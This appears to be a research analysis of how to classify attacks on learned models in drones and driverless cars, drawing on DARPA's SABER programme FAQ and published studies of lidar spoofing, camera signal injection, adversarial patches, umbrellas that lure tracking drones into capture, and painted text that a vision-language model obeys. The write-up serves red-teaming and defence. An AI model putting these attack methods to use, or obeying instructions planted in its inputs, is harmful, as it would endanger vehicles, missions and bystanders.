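DARPA allows the red team to use any method of access, but the effect must be a direct impact on AI components (FAQ, answer 24). It also allows attacks on software components and communication pathways when their purpose is to create AI attack effects (answer 84), and tampering with the environment in which a model runs (answer 86). On the drone, for example, an intruder might change the inference software so that it halves every confidence score. A detection of the lorry at 0.91 would reach the planner as 0.455, probably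 below its threshold, and the drone would ignore the lorry even though the model's weights were unchanged.

These answers suggest a broad reading of "AI component", which DARPA had favoured from the start. Two months before the solicitation, DARPA's *Request for Information* (2025) asked industry and universities for techniques that considered the whole development and deployment pipeline as well as the model. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Bastian said that earlier work had been "overly focused on the model". His slides mark eight points of attack on an example pipeline, starting with the surroundings in which developers gather training data and including the sensors, the database, the model and the feed to the deployed model.

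However, not every communication pathway counts. In answer 43, DARPA said it was not interested in cyber attacks on the defending team's command-and-control nodes, the points from which people direct the machines. It gave no reason, but this answer can be reconciled with answer 84 by considering what each link carries. The drone's radio link carries commands and also video that later becomes training data. An attacker who corrupts the video on its way to the database could cause errors in the next version of the detector, which answer 84 would allow, whereas blocking only the commands would not change the detector.

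Blocking the commands could still be one step in an AI kill chain. DARPA's slide on the drone exercise pairs electronic warfare that removes human control with manipulation of the data the drone's autonomy relies on. Presumably the jamming matters because it leaves the drone under the control of its learned models.

**Cyber exploits against AI.** One bidder objected that a cyber exploit that works against an AI-enhanced camera is still cyber. DARPA did not deny this, but replied in answer 12 that the emphasis should be on the AI-specific features or components of the target. The "or" matters because an attack can alter an AI component without exploiting a weakness specific to machine learning. Halving the confidence scores is one example, since an intruder could rewrite any program's output in the same way. A rule that required an AI-specific weakness would exclude this attack, and answer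 86 suggests that DARPA wants it included.

The answers are good evidence of what DARPA wanted to buy, but their value as evidence is limited beyond that. DARPA wrote them by 31 March 2025 to help companies prepare bids, not as doctrine. Many are one sentence long, and at least one doesn't match its question.

### Correct outputs and faulty code

Answer 74 is the hardest to reconcile with the others. The bidder asked whether an AI attack effect could include cases where the AI's output stays "correct" by some objective measure but the system still fails because of a weakness in downstream code. DARPA replied, "As long as it results in an intended operational effect."

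Suppose the drone's planner has room in memory for 50 detections and never checks how many arrive. If the enemy parks 60 real lorries in a field, the detector correctly reports all 60, the planner's memory overflows, and the drone stops following its route. Under answer 74, this is an AI attack effect. But the solicitation excludes attacks that "directly manipulate components down-stream of the AI components", and the only component that failed here is the planner, which is downstream of the detector.

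The word "directly" is enough to avoid a contradiction, because the enemy only arranged the scene and it was the detector's output that crashed the planner. The case still fits poorly with SABER's purpose, because the weakness is an ordinary software flaw that the attacker happens to reach through a model. A flawless detector would also report 60 lorries, and the planner would still crash. Retraining the detector therefore wouldn't help, but a one-line check in the planner would.

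In question 76, another bidder asked about nearly the same case, in which the AI correctly handles an input that the attacker designed so that the output causes a cyber effect in non-AI components. DARPA first replied that a cyber vector with an AI effect is in scope, which is the reverse of the bidder's case. It then added, "Don't care about creating cyber effects."

One way to reconcile the two answers is to apply answer 74 when the attacker wants the mission to fail and answer 76 when the attacker wants a foothold in another computer. This does not settle the case of the 60 lorries, because a crashed planner is both a cyber effect and a failed mission. DARPA has not said which answer should prevail, but answer 76 fits better with a programme about weaknesses that come from AI.

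### The argument and its premises

DARPA never sets out its reasoning as a formal argument, but the definitions and rulings amount to something like this:

1. What an attack acts on determines what kind of attack it is.
2. The means can come from any field.
3. Weights, training data and inference software are files and programs that an intruder can alter.
4. Therefore, a cyber intrusion can be an attack on AI.

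The third premise is hard to dispute, since the weights are stored on the drone's computer like any other file. The other two need closer examination.

The first premise is one of several possible ways to classify attacks. A security team could instead classify them by their means and record the relabelled footage as a database intrusion. This would be accurate, but it could mislead whoever has to deal with the damage, because removing the intruder doesn't retrain the detector. NIST (2025) classifies attacks by the stage of the model's life at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Under that scheme, the relabelling is poisoning whether the attacker came in over the network or bribed a labeller. NIST's scheme is better for showing when the harm entered the model, while DARPA's is better for showing how the attacker reached it.

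The premise should also classify an attack by whether its harm passes through a model's output, because "acts on" gives the wrong answer in some cases. A pattern on a lorry's roof acts on the lorry, which isn't part of the drone's pipeline, yet it is a standard example of an attack on a learned model. It passes the output test because it makes the detector report an empty road. An intruder who deletes the file of weights acts directly on an AI component, but has done much the same thing as one who deletes the mission files. The command to the wheels fails the test because no model's output changes.

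*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) raises a more basic objection. It argues that AI red-teaming is a specialised form of cyber red-teaming, and that because attackers ignore the distinction between AI and other software, a team that tests only one of them fails to imitate a real adversary. SABER partly meets this objection, since its red team may use cyber, electronic and physical means as freely as an enemy would. But the team is less free to choose what effect to cause. An enemy who controlled the drone's flight computer could stop the rotors, while SABER's team would have to find and attack the detector.

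A classification of attacks can be useful without matching the way attackers think, so the objection doesn't refute the first premise. It does limit what anyone can conclude from SABER's results. They should show how much risk the learned components add, but a vehicle that does well could still be easy to stop with a jammer.

The second premise is well supported. In answer 23, DARPA says that cyber is only one method of poisoning data and that there could be physical and electronic equivalents. The example of the bribed labeller suggests that the premise could go further, since bribery falls outside the technical fields DARPA names. The missing column in DARPA's table is not evidence against the premise, because whether an attack is in scope does not depend on that column.

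An intrusion that alters a model's weights is still a cyber attack, even if it is classed by its effect as an attack on an AI component. It also meets the doctrinal test for a cyberspace attack that Olson and colleagues cite. Anyone counting incidents has to decide in advance whether to count such a case by its means, its effect or both.

### A working definition

From here on, an AI attack effect is *degraded or denied operation of a system, caused by an adversary who manipulates the output of a learned model in that system*. The attack vector can be physical, cyber or electronic, or it can be a crafted input. The main change from DARPA's wording is that the adversary manipulates the output of a learned model rather than the output of the whole system. This builds the scope rule into the definition, so taking over the steering no longer qualifies.

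Under this definition, the relabelled footage, the altered terrain model and the halved confidence scores all qualify if the vehicle or drone does its job worse as a result. Stealing the weights does not qualify by itself. It makes no difference whether the attacker used AI as a tool. The definition also requires an adversary, so a detector that misses a lorry in fog has not been attacked, even if the operator can't tell the failure from an attack.

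Two kinds of case remain open. In the first, a correct output crashes faulty code, as with the 60 lorries. DARPA would count this as an attack on AI, but there are good reasons to call it a cyber effect. In the second, an intruder deletes the detector's weights or an attacker blinds its camera, leaving it with nothing to report. It is debatable whether preventing an output is a way of manipulating it, and the definition doesn't resolve this.

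## Cases that are hard to classify

Under the working definition, an attack counts as an attack on AI if the adversary manipulates a learned model's output. Many attacks on sensors do this without exploiting any weakness in the model. If a laser makes a distance sensor report a car that isn't there, even a flawless detector might report the car. Calling this an attack on AI fits the definition, but could lead to the wrong engineers being assigned to fix it.

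### Three tests

An attack passes the location test if it acts on an AI component, meaning that its harm reaches the vehicle's behaviour through a learned model's output. A diagram of the system is usually enough to work this out in advance.

The replacement test substitutes an imagined perfect interpreter for the model and gives it exactly the same data. The interpreter draws the conclusion that the data best support, or reports that it can't tell if they support none. If this substitution would remove the harm, the fault was in the model; otherwise, it was in the data.

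The fidelity test is whether the sensor still reports the scene accurately. *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses*, a survey of attacks on sensors, makes a similar distinction. It covers attacks that change the values a system processes but "do not change the measured quantity itself". Using electromagnetic signals to alter a microphone's recording is such an attack, but holding a flame to a temperature sensor is not, because the sensor really is hot.

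The result of the fidelity test depends on what the sensor is meant to measure. Forged satellite signals do reach the drone's antenna, so a receiver meant only to record radio waves would record them accurately. But a navigation receiver is meant to measure position, and the position it calculates from those signals is wrong.

The table applies the tests to seven cases. In each column, "yes" points towards an attack on AI.

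| Case | Location: does the harm pass through a learned model? | Replacement: would a perfect interpreter remove the harm? | Fidelity: does the sensor report truthfully? |
|---|---|---|---|
| False satellite signals fed to a conventional filter | No | No learned model to replace | No |
| False laser returns that create a phantom obstacle for a learned detector | Yes | Yes for a crude phantom, no for a convincing one | No |
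| A laser that blinds a camera | Only if the detector still gives an answer | No, though it might prevent a crash | No |
| Electromagnetic interference that subtly alters an image | Yes | Yes | No |
| A radio waveform crafted to fool a learned signal classifier | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A decoy that would also fool a person | Yes | No | Yes |
| Written text that a vision-language model obeys | Yes | Yes, unless the text is a good forgery of a genuine order | Yes |

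### False positions

A drone's navigation software typically combines satellite positions with a prediction based on its motion sensors. A simple filter moves its estimate part of the way from the predicted position towards the measured one:

new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction)

K is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much weight the filter gives to satellite positions. Suppose K is 0.1, the motion sensors are accurate, and a spoofer supplies positions 100 m too far east. The first update moves the estimate 10 m east and the second moves it another 9 m. After n updates the error is 100 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) m, or about 65 m after ten.

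No part of the filter's calculation came from training, so the case fails the location test. It also fails the fidelity test, and the replacement test does not apply because there is no learned model to replace. Applying the replacement test anyway would wrongly classify a hand-written formula as AI. A perfect interpreter would detect that the satellite position had jumped 100 m while the motion sensors recorded no such movement, and it could prevent the harm by ignoring the satellites. The replacement test therefore makes sense only for attacks that have already passed the location test.

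False laser returns can also mislead conventional navigation. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) examined spoofing attacks on three popular methods that estimate a vehicle's position from lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. The attacks target scan matching, which lines up the latest measurements with a map or earlier measurements, usually using geometry rather than a learned model.

### Phantom obstacles

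A lidar fires a laser pulse and times its reflection. The light travels out and back, so the distance is the speed of light multiplied by half the time. A timing error of 10 nanoseconds changes the measured distance by about 1.5 m. Thousands of these measurements form a point cloud, a three-dimensional picture made of dots. An attacker's laser can add false dots. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) explains that the lidar accepts them because they arrive through the same physical channel as real reflections.

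A lidar phantom could fool even a flawless detector if it were realistic enough, and phantoms have improved a great deal. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023) report in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* that a car close in front of a vehicle normally produces about 2,000 points across 15 degrees. Earlier attackers could inject fewer than 200 points across less than 8 degrees, so they relied on the detector to mistake a sparse cluster for a car. Sato and colleagues used better optics and electronics to inject more than 6,000 points across more than 80 degrees, and could form them into the shape of a car or a person. They concluded that an attacker no longer always needs a flaw in the detector.

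The same researchers also came close to running a real replacement test. They trained one detector design on five different datasets and gave all five versions the same kinds of simulated phantom car at 15 distances. They counted a trial as a success for the attacker if the detector reported any object that overlapped the phantom. When the phantom was well formed, the success rate was between 88% and 100% for every version. The researchers then simulated lidars that vary the timing of their pulses, which scatters the false points. The choice of model made much more difference with these scattered phantoms, and the average success rate was 10% for one version and 100% for another.

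The versions that ignored the scattered points aren't necessarily better detectors, since they might also miss real cars that return only a few points. But some of the others clearly detected cars too readily. Two of the five reported a vehicle even when the researchers had cut the phantom down to 10 randomly chosen points.

A convincing phantom is hard to produce. Of the seven lidars in the injection measurements, only the VLP-16, a 2016 model, allowed the researchers to place points in a chosen pattern. Even on that lidar, the whole pattern typically shifted by about 35 cm from one frame to the next. Software that interpreted the points perfectly would report a car from a single frame, but with several seconds of data it might detect that the car was shaking.

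Extra frames don't always help a real model. *ATLAS* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on lidar perception, includes models that combine several frames, to study how false points enter a model's memory and how the errors build up. Most of its phantoms contain between 100 and 1,000 points. A real car close to the vehicle would return far more, so the benchmark probably measures the detector's weaknesses more than the limits of the data.

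The best evidence that a phantom can stop a moving vehicle comes from a test without a learned detector. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (2025), Sato, Suzuki and colleagues aimed a laser from the roadside at a small vehicle running Autoware.ai, an open-source driving system. They injected a phantom wall while the vehicle drove at 15 km/h, and it stopped and stayed stopped for the rest of the attack. The vehicle detected obstacles with Euclidean clustering, which groups points that lie close together and needs no training, so the experiment fails the location test. The same laser and phantom would have passed the test if the vehicle had used a learned detector.

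Sato and colleagues did use learned detectors when they made real objects disappear. As a car carrying a lidar approached a pedestrian at 60 km/h, their laser replaced most of the returns from the pedestrian with points at random distances. The detector missed the pedestrian at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 m away, which is its braking distance at that speed. The experiment shows only that detection failed, not that the car would have crashed, because the detector wasn't controlling the car and the pedestrian stood beside the lane. Completely fooling the detector seemed to require removing at least 95% of the pedestrian's points. Even a perfect interpreter could hardly have found a person in the points that were left, so the attack fails the replacement test even though a learned model gave the wrong answer.

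These classifications apply whether or not the attack uses a laser. *PhantomLiDAR* (2024) used electromagnetic interference against five commercial lidars and injected more than 16,000 false points on the VLP-16. The interference also hid objects and switched off some of the lidars.

### Blinded and disturbed cameras

Blinding a camera by shining a laser into its lens is an established attack. *Modeling Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Camera-based Smart Systems* (2024) lists it together with ultrasound, which can disturb a camera's stabiliser and blur the picture. If the laser turns every frame white, the camera no longer captures the scene, so no person or model could find a lorry in the frame.

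The location test is harder to apply because the same laser can pass or fail it depending on a few lines of ordinary code in the camera software. If the software passes the white frame to the detector and the detector returns an empty list, the planner receives the same message as it would for an empty road, so the attacker has manipulated the model's output. If the software discards the frame as unusable, the model produces no output to manipulate.

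*SoK* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a review of 53 papers on the security of AI in driverless vehicles, broadly defines the availability of an AI component as its ability to provide timely and reliable outputs. Its examples of attacks on availability include interrupting a component's input, so blinding the camera or unplugging it would count. This definition is a sensible description of what the vehicle has lost, but under it almost any sensor failure that an adversary causes counts as an attack on AI.

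A perfect interpreter might still prevent a crash by reporting that it could not see, so that the vehicle could slow down. Sato and colleagues recommend checks of this kind and mention that Tesla's cars show an alert when all three front cameras fail. But a drone that turns back because it cannot see has still failed to find the lorry. Anyone using the replacement test has to specify the harm first, because a perfect interpreter may prevent a collision but not a failed mission.

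Electromagnetic interference can cause errors even when the scene stays visible. A camera's cables and circuits can act as unintended antennas and pick up radio energy, which adds to the camera's signal. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used this effect in *Rainbow Artifacts from Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* to add semi-transparent coloured bands to pictures from a CMOS sensor, the most common type. They displayed 93 street scenes on a screen, captured them with and without interference, and ran six detectors on the images.

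The interference harmed some detectors much more than others. Recall, the share of real objects that a detector finds, fell from 0.719 to 0.513 for one detector in the widely used YOLO family and by more than 0.15 for the three other YOLO detectors tested. It fell by about 0.04 for DETR and by less than 0.01 for Faster R-CNN. Since a person can see the street through the bands, a perfect interpreter presumably could too. The case passes the replacement test and fails the fidelity test, because the attack exploits weaknesses in both the camera and the model. The results come from a laboratory bench, where the antenna was about 5 cm from the camera's cable, so they are weak evidence of how the attack would affect a drone in flight.

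*CamPI* describes an attack that exploits weaknesses in both the camera and the model. It injects signals into the camera's power supply to produce striped patterns, which are optimised as adversarial examples using a simulation of the camera. Either shielding the power supply or strengthening the model could defeat it.

Interference with a different type of sensor, the CCD, can also produce a picture that fools people. In *GhostShot*, Ren, Jiang and colleagues (2025) inserted whole images into the output of 15 cameras with CCD sensors, which are common in scientific and industrial equipment. They added cars and people to 60 dimly lit scenes and tested three detectors. The success rate was 96.67% to 100% for cars, depending on the detector, and 100% for people. *GhostShot* reports that inserted images could also mislead human viewers "to some extent". If an inserted car is good enough that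 a careful viewer would also report it, the attack fails the replacement test. The detection tests used an antenna 7 cm from the camera, and the researchers saw no similar effect in CMOS cameras.

*GhostShot* also raises the question of how close to perfect the interpreter should be. Ren and colleagues ran their altered pictures through two programs that detect forged images. One usually missed the forgery, but the other proved effective. Some of the inserted pictures therefore contained traces of the attack that a perfect interpreter would have found. If the test required a perfect interpreter, very few attacks would fail the replacement test, and it would be useless. A more practical standard is a careful expert with the same data and plenty of time. By that standard, the coloured bands count as a problem for the model, while a convincing inserted car counts as a problem for the camera.

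### Crafted radio signals

Some military receivers detect transmitters and use a learned model to identify them. Suppose a drone carries one, and the operators of an enemy radar add a small, calculated component to their signal so that the model labels the radar as a mobile-phone mast. The receiver accurately records the waves that reach its antenna, and an expert who studied the recording would still recognise a radar. All three tests therefore point to an attack on AI, although the attacker used only electromagnetic energy and an electronic-warfare unit would probably carry out the attack.

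This also differs from jamming in the power it needs. For the linear classifier described earlier, random noise had to be about √n times as large as a coordinated change to n inputs to have the same effect. Power rises with the square of a signal's size, so noise would need about n times the power. For a classifier that examines 1,000 samples, that is a factor of 1,000, or 30 dB. This figure assumes that the crafted component lines up exactly with the samples the model receives, but in practice delays, reflections and movement all disturb the alignment.

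If the radar's operators transmitted an exact copy of a phone mast's signal, the expert would be fooled too. The signal would then be a radio decoy and would fail the replacement test.

DARPA appears to accept learned radio receivers as targets. A prospective bidder for SABER asked about drones whose radios use AI to detect and characterise signals. DARPA replied in answer 7 that this was fine if the system "enables the AI to do its function". The wording is loose, since the AI in the bidder's example is part of the radio system, but it gives no reason to exclude such receivers.

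### Decoys and camouflage

Decoys are much older than machine learning. If the enemy parks inflatable lorries in a field, the drone's camera records them accurately, the detector reports lorries, and the drone circles them. The attack passes the location and fidelity tests. But if the decoys would also fool a person watching the same video, even a perfect interpreter would have no reason to doubt them, so the attack fails the replacement test. Better training won't help, because nothing in the images shows that the lorries are fake.

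A thermal camera could expose a fabric decoy lorry, because the decoy has no warm engine. DARPA expects SABER's red team to consider effects on more than one sensor (answer 95), and the bidder's question describes a drone with colour and thermal cameras. In the replacement test, the perfect interpreter should receive only the data that the model received. Otherwise, the benefit of adding a thermal camera would look like an improvement in the model.

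Whether a decoy causes an error depends on the model's task. In the Autoware.ai road tests, the obstacle was an inflatable car the size of an SUV. Without the laser, the vehicle stopped 7 m short of it, which was correct because there was a real object in the road. The same inflatable would be a successful decoy against a drone looking for vehicles to report.

Camouflage hides a real object instead of showing a false one, but the replacement test works the same way. A net that makes a lorry invisible to a person leaves nothing in the picture for any interpreter to find. A roof pattern that fools the detector while the lorry is in plain view passes the test. Much real camouflage falls between these cases. Branches tied to a lorry might fool the detector and a hurried operator, but not an analyst with an hour to study the frame.

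### Written commands

A vision-language model takes pictures and text as input and produces text, which may include instructions for a machine. Suppose an operator tells a drone that uses such a model to survey a road, and someone has painted "LAND HERE" on a nearby roof. The model reads the words correctly, and the drone lands.

The camera worked and the model read the words in the scene correctly, but it treated them as if they had come from the operator. In this respect the attack is more like using a stolen password than hiding a lorry with a pattern.

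A perfect interpreter would note that the roof had writing on it and carry on with the survey, so the attack passes the replacement test. This assumes the interpreter knows whose orders to follow, which is not always obvious. A driverless car should obey some written instructions, such as a police sign closing a road. A good forgery of that sign would stop a careful human driver too, so it is better classed as a decoy.

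A machine can act on text in an image without using a learned model. Ren and colleagues inserted false QR codes into camera images, including one that encoded a malicious script, and tested them on more than ten scanning systems. Every system decoded them as intended. The scanners worked correctly, and any harm would come from whatever acted on the result. For the drone, too, the most reliable fix may be a rule outside the model that text in an image cannot authorise a landing. Training the model to ignore such text could help, but the rule would still work if the training failed.

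This case passes all three tests but would still be outside SABER, because the programme focuses on discriminative models.

### Choosing a test

The location test is the best one for setting the scope of a trial, because organisers have to decide in advance which attacks to allow and can usually apply it with just a diagram of the vehicle. The replacement test is unsuitable because it may classify a phantom of 200 points differently from one of 2,000, and the red team may not know beforehand how many points it can inject. The fidelity test would exclude attacks that DARPA clearly wants. Answer 25 gives two examples of combining access with an AI attack effect, which are hacking a sensor to corrupt its images and placing a patch in the surroundings. The fidelity test would exclude the first because the sensor's output is no longer accurate.

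The location test includes decoys and near-perfect phantoms, even though no detector could have done better against them with the same data. A trial that counted them with other attacks would make the learned model look worse than it is. Organisers can avoid this by allowing such attacks and reporting their results separately.

Investigators diagnosing a failure should start with the fidelity test, which shows whether the data were already wrong when they reached the model. They need something to compare the data with, such as a second sensor or a survey of the site. Data from some sensors can also show signs of interference. Ren and colleagues point out that CCD sensors have pixels at the edge that receive no light, so an unusual signal from those pixels suggests interference. Sato and colleagues expect the scattered points left by a lidar removal attack to be easy to recognise.

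Often there will be no such clue. The kind of interference that Zhang and colleagues studied does not trigger the usual digital integrity checks, because the image is already wrong when the camera digitizes it. According to *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (2026), there was still no reliable, lightweight way to detect these attacks without extra hardware. If a drone returns with a strange image and has no second camera for comparison, investigators may be unable to tell what caused it.

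The replacement test is the most useful one for deciding which part of the system to repair. No perfect interpreter exists, but engineers can approximate one by giving the recorded data to several other models and to an expert. If some of them find the lorry, the data contained the necessary information, and the developers can work on improving the detector. If they all fail, the system probably needs a better sensor, an additional sensor or more protection for the existing one.

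A "yes" on the replacement test means that improving the model could work, but it may not be the easiest repair. Better shielding against the coloured bands would protect all six detectors at once. Repairing only the sensor is not always enough, however. In simulations by Sato and colleagues, varying the timing of a lidar's pulses cut the average success rate of the phantom-car attack to 30% or less for three of the five versions of the detector. Against the version trained on the nuScenes dataset, the attack still succeeded every time.

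## When a model's error becomes a failed mission

A learned model's wrong answer counts as an AI attack effect only if it makes the vehicle do its job worse. If a drone's detector misses a lorry in one frame and finds it in the next, the drone will probably still circle the lorry. Shen and colleagues' review of research on driverless vehicles describes two gaps that an attack has to cross before it affects the vehicle's performance.

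The system-to-AI gap is the difference between what an attacker can change in the world and what has to change in the model's input. An attack designed on a computer is a set of pixel values. To use it against a real drone, the attacker has to reproduce those values in paint or print, which reaches the model only through the air, a lens and the camera's software. Distance alone can make the attack fail. An object's width in an image is inversely proportional to its distance, so a roof pattern 60 pixels wide from 30 m is 6 pixels wide from 300 m, with most of its detail gone.

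The AI-to-system gap is the gap between a model's error and a change in the vehicle's behaviour. Testing whether an attack crosses it requires a closed loop, in which the model's output steers the vehicle and the vehicle's new position determines the next image. Of the 63 entries for attacks and defences that Shen and colleagues tabulated from 53 papers, only 16 (25.4%) involved such a test of the whole system, in simulation or on a real vehicle. For camera-based object detection, the most studied target, the share was 7.4%. The review left out papers that altered pixels without showing that an attacker could do so in practice, so the share across all research was probably lower. One obstacle is that a suitable vehicle can cost $250,000. *AD²* (2026), a simulation study of attacks on driving systems, still describes closed-loop testing as rare.

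### Following one missed detection

Suppose a driverless car approaches a stop sign at 30 mph, and its detector misses the sign in one frame. At 20 frames a second, the car travels about 0.7 m before the next frame.

The detector's output usually goes to a tracker, which links detections of the same object from frame to frame. A typical tracker starts a track after several consecutive detections and deletes it after several consecutive misses, so a single missed frame doesn't delete the track. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) compares tracker settings from different sources. Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu, starts a track after 4 detections and deletes it after 6 misses. A tracker from a research paper also needs 4 detections but deletes the track only after 40 misses. At 30 mph, the car travels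 about 4 m in 6 frames and 27 m in 40.

Even frequent misses may have no effect. If an attack hides the sign in 90% of frames, and frames are independent, the chance of missing it in 6 given consecutive frames is 53%, and in 40 it is 1.5%. But requiring consecutive detections before starting a track helps an attacker who can hide the sign from the moment it comes into range. The chance of detecting it in 4 given consecutive frames is 1 in 10,000, so the tracker may never start a track.

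Sensor fusion combines the camera's results with another source, such as lidar or a map that marks stop signs. If the software accepts an object that either source reports, the map can supply a stop sign the camera missed, but a phantom object from either source also gets through. If the software requires both sources to agree, it rejects more phantoms, but a miss by either source hides a real object.

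The car takes about 15 m to stop from 30 mph, so a missed detection of the stop sign at 45 m is harmless if the detector finds the sign soon afterwards. A miss after the car has started braking may not matter either, unless the planner cancels the stop as soon as the sign's track disappears.

These stages can also make an error worse. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022), a RAND report, describes how an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car had a camera, lidar and radar, and nobody had attacked it. In the 5.6 seconds before impact, its software changed its classification of the pedestrian at least six times. Each time it discarded the record of her movement, so it had too little history to predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's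 history when its classification changes, and US accident investigators reported that this version would have prevented the collision.

### Stop signs in simulation

Shen and colleagues tested three published attacks that hide stop signs, using a simulated car in 45 combinations of speed, lighting and weather. Two of the attacks never made the car cross the stop line. The third succeeded only at 10 mph, the lowest speed, although it made the detector miss the sign in more than 90% of frames within 10 m. The car had usually detected the sign from further away, and its tracker kept the sign in memory. At 10 mph the car took longer to cover the last few metres, so the detector missed the sign in enough consecutive frames for the tracker to delete it.

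Wang and colleagues printed stop signs with published attack patterns, filmed them on a real road from 45 m down to 4 m, and measured how often four detectors found them. A driving simulator then deleted a car's stop-sign detections at random to match those rates. In ten runs at each of 25, 30 and 35 mph, none of the attacks made the car cross the stop line.

The most successful attack in this group had a 71.2% success rate against its detector, but most of that apparent success came from the detector's short range. The figure is an average over nine distance bands, and in five of them the detector couldn't find an ordinary stop sign either. Averaged the same way, its miss rate for the ordinary sign was about 66%.

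Another attack failed because it worked at the wrong distance. At 30 mph the car had to detect the sign from more than 15 m away, and the detector still found the altered sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 m.

Wang and colleagues then redesigned some of the attacks to account for the car's braking distance and tracker. The share of runs in which the car crossed the line rose from zero to between 10% and 100%, depending on the attack and the speed, with an average of about 70%. The earlier attacks had failed partly because their designers had targeted only the detector.

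Even the original attacks sometimes succeeded. When Wang and colleagues varied the tracker and the braking, one attack succeeded in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with Autoware's when the car braked gently, but never when it braked hard. They also tested a published T-shirt pattern that hides pedestrians from detectors. Without any redesign of the pattern, the simulated car hit the pedestrian in 47% of runs on average. The comparison doesn't include pedestrians in ordinary clothes, so the detectors' own limits may account for some of those collisions.

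Deleting detections at random also makes the simulation less realistic. A pattern that fools a detector in one frame will probably fool it in the next, because the view has hardly changed. Real misses therefore tend to come in longer runs, which an attacker needs to make a tracker drop an object. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites the 2023 results as a main reason for running closed-loop tests on hardware.

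### Stop signs on commercial cars

Commercial cars are a harder target because their makers don't publish their sign-recognition models. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested three published attacks on four recent cars from leading brands in the US. They designed the attack patterns using two substitute detectors, then drove each car towards the altered signs. They counted an attack as successful if the car did not display the sign when the driver needed it.

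Of the 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and substitute detector, 28 failed in all three runs and two succeeded in all three. The success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' tests on unfamiliar research models. The published rates were also poor predictors of which attack would work. An attack with a published rate of 89.8% failed on every car, while one with a rate of 18.9% hid a stop sign from one car every time.

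Wang and colleagues suggest that the cars' memory explains much of the difference. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. These cars seem to keep a sign's location in memory until they pass it, however long that takes.

A memory of this kind makes hiding a sign harder and faking one easier. Suppose a car has five separate opportunities to detect a sign, and an attack has a 50% chance of succeeding each time. The attack has about a 3% chance of succeeding all five times, as it must to hide a real sign, and about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once, which is enough to put a false sign in the car's memory.

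Memory can't be the whole explanation, though, because the car without it resisted every attack, and both successful attacks were on a car that had it. The cars' detectors probably differ from the research models in other ways that matter.

These tests took place at 5 mph on a car park roof on sunny afternoons. They measured what the car displayed, not how it drove, so they only partly address the AI-to-system gap. A driver who sees the sign will stop regardless of what the display shows.

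### A drone that follows too closely

An attack can change a vehicle's behaviour without hiding an object completely. In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) attacked person-following drones by making the person seem further away.

A drone that follows a target uses a learned model to draw a box around the target in each frame. If the box shrinks, the control software flies the drone closer, because a smaller box normally means the target is moving away. In one attack, the target opens an umbrella with a printed pattern that makes the model draw the box too small. If the pattern halves the box's width, the drone closes to half its original distance, where the box returns to its original width. The pattern has to keep working as the drone approaches, because each movement changes the next frame.

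Xie and colleagues built a tracking drone and designed umbrellas to attack it, using full knowledge of its tracking model. In physical closed-loop tests, the umbrellas always drew the drone close enough for someone to capture it, interfere with its sensors or make it crash. The researchers then tried the attack on three commercial drones, two from DJI and one from HoverAir, without knowing their tracking models. They report that it affected all three, and they demonstrated captures and crashes. The study mainly concerns drones that follow people from within 20 m, the usual range for consumer drones.

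The error affects the drone's control because little in the system can correct it. The tracker is the learned model under attack, and the usual control method estimates distance only from the size of the bounding box. A separate rangefinder could reveal that the estimate is wrong. The drone also never loses its target, so a rule that triggers after several missed frames would not activate.

Driving systems that use a single network to turn camera images into steering and braking usually have no separate tracker. In its simulations, *AD²* found that such systems drove significantly worse when only some of the camera's frames were disturbed.

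### RAND's sceptical assessment

Zhang and colleagues at RAND studied a different scenario, in which the US military uses aerial cameras, imaging radar and intercepted communications to search for a valuable asset that the enemy is trying to hide. They concluded that attacks designed to hide objects were possible in theory but "infeasible in most cases".

The main field test used a Jeep in the desert. The researchers designed patches with full knowledge of three detectors, and adding the patches digitally to test images cut detection almost to zero. They then printed the patches, attached them to the Jeep and filmed it from a drone at heights of up to 400 feet. At 100 feet, the patches caused two of the detectors to identify the Jeep as two separate objects. Above about 100 feet, the patches stopped working because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern.

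RAND estimated that hiding something from a distant surveillance aircraft might take a patch the size of a football field. The estimate would hold for a camera with a fixed view, but surveillance aircraft can carry powerful lenses, and a lens that enlarges a vehicle enough for a detector to find it also enlarges the patch. Distance therefore protects the detector only if the detector can recognise a vehicle from less detail than the patch needs to work.

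RAND also argued that even a patch that worked in 99% of frames would let the detector find a moving vehicle once every 3.3 seconds in ordinary video, and it thought a clever program could build a track from those detections. But a program that needed four detections in a row would wait about 39 days on average. Both figures assume that errors in different frames are independent, which is unlikely for the reason given above, so neither is a good prediction.

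RAND also found that cruder methods often worked better. A sophisticated attack on voice recordings reduced a speaker-recognition system's accuracy from 82% to 70%, while adding static reduced it to 56%. The sophisticated attack was designed for speech transcription, a different task, so the comparison is not quite fair. In simulated radar images, metal reflectors on vehicles cut a detector's score from 57% to 32%, but retraining brought it back to 56%.

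Newer evidence partly supports RAND's conclusion. The stop-sign studies confirm that hiding an object from a moving vehicle is much harder than fooling a detector. The umbrella attack is consistent with the Jeep test, since its distance of 20 m (about 66 feet) is well inside the range at which RAND's patches had some effect. But it also shows that a person can carry an effective pattern, whereas RAND thought patches were feasible only for targets that stay more or less in place. RAND was considering aircraft at long range, and small drones often fly much closer.

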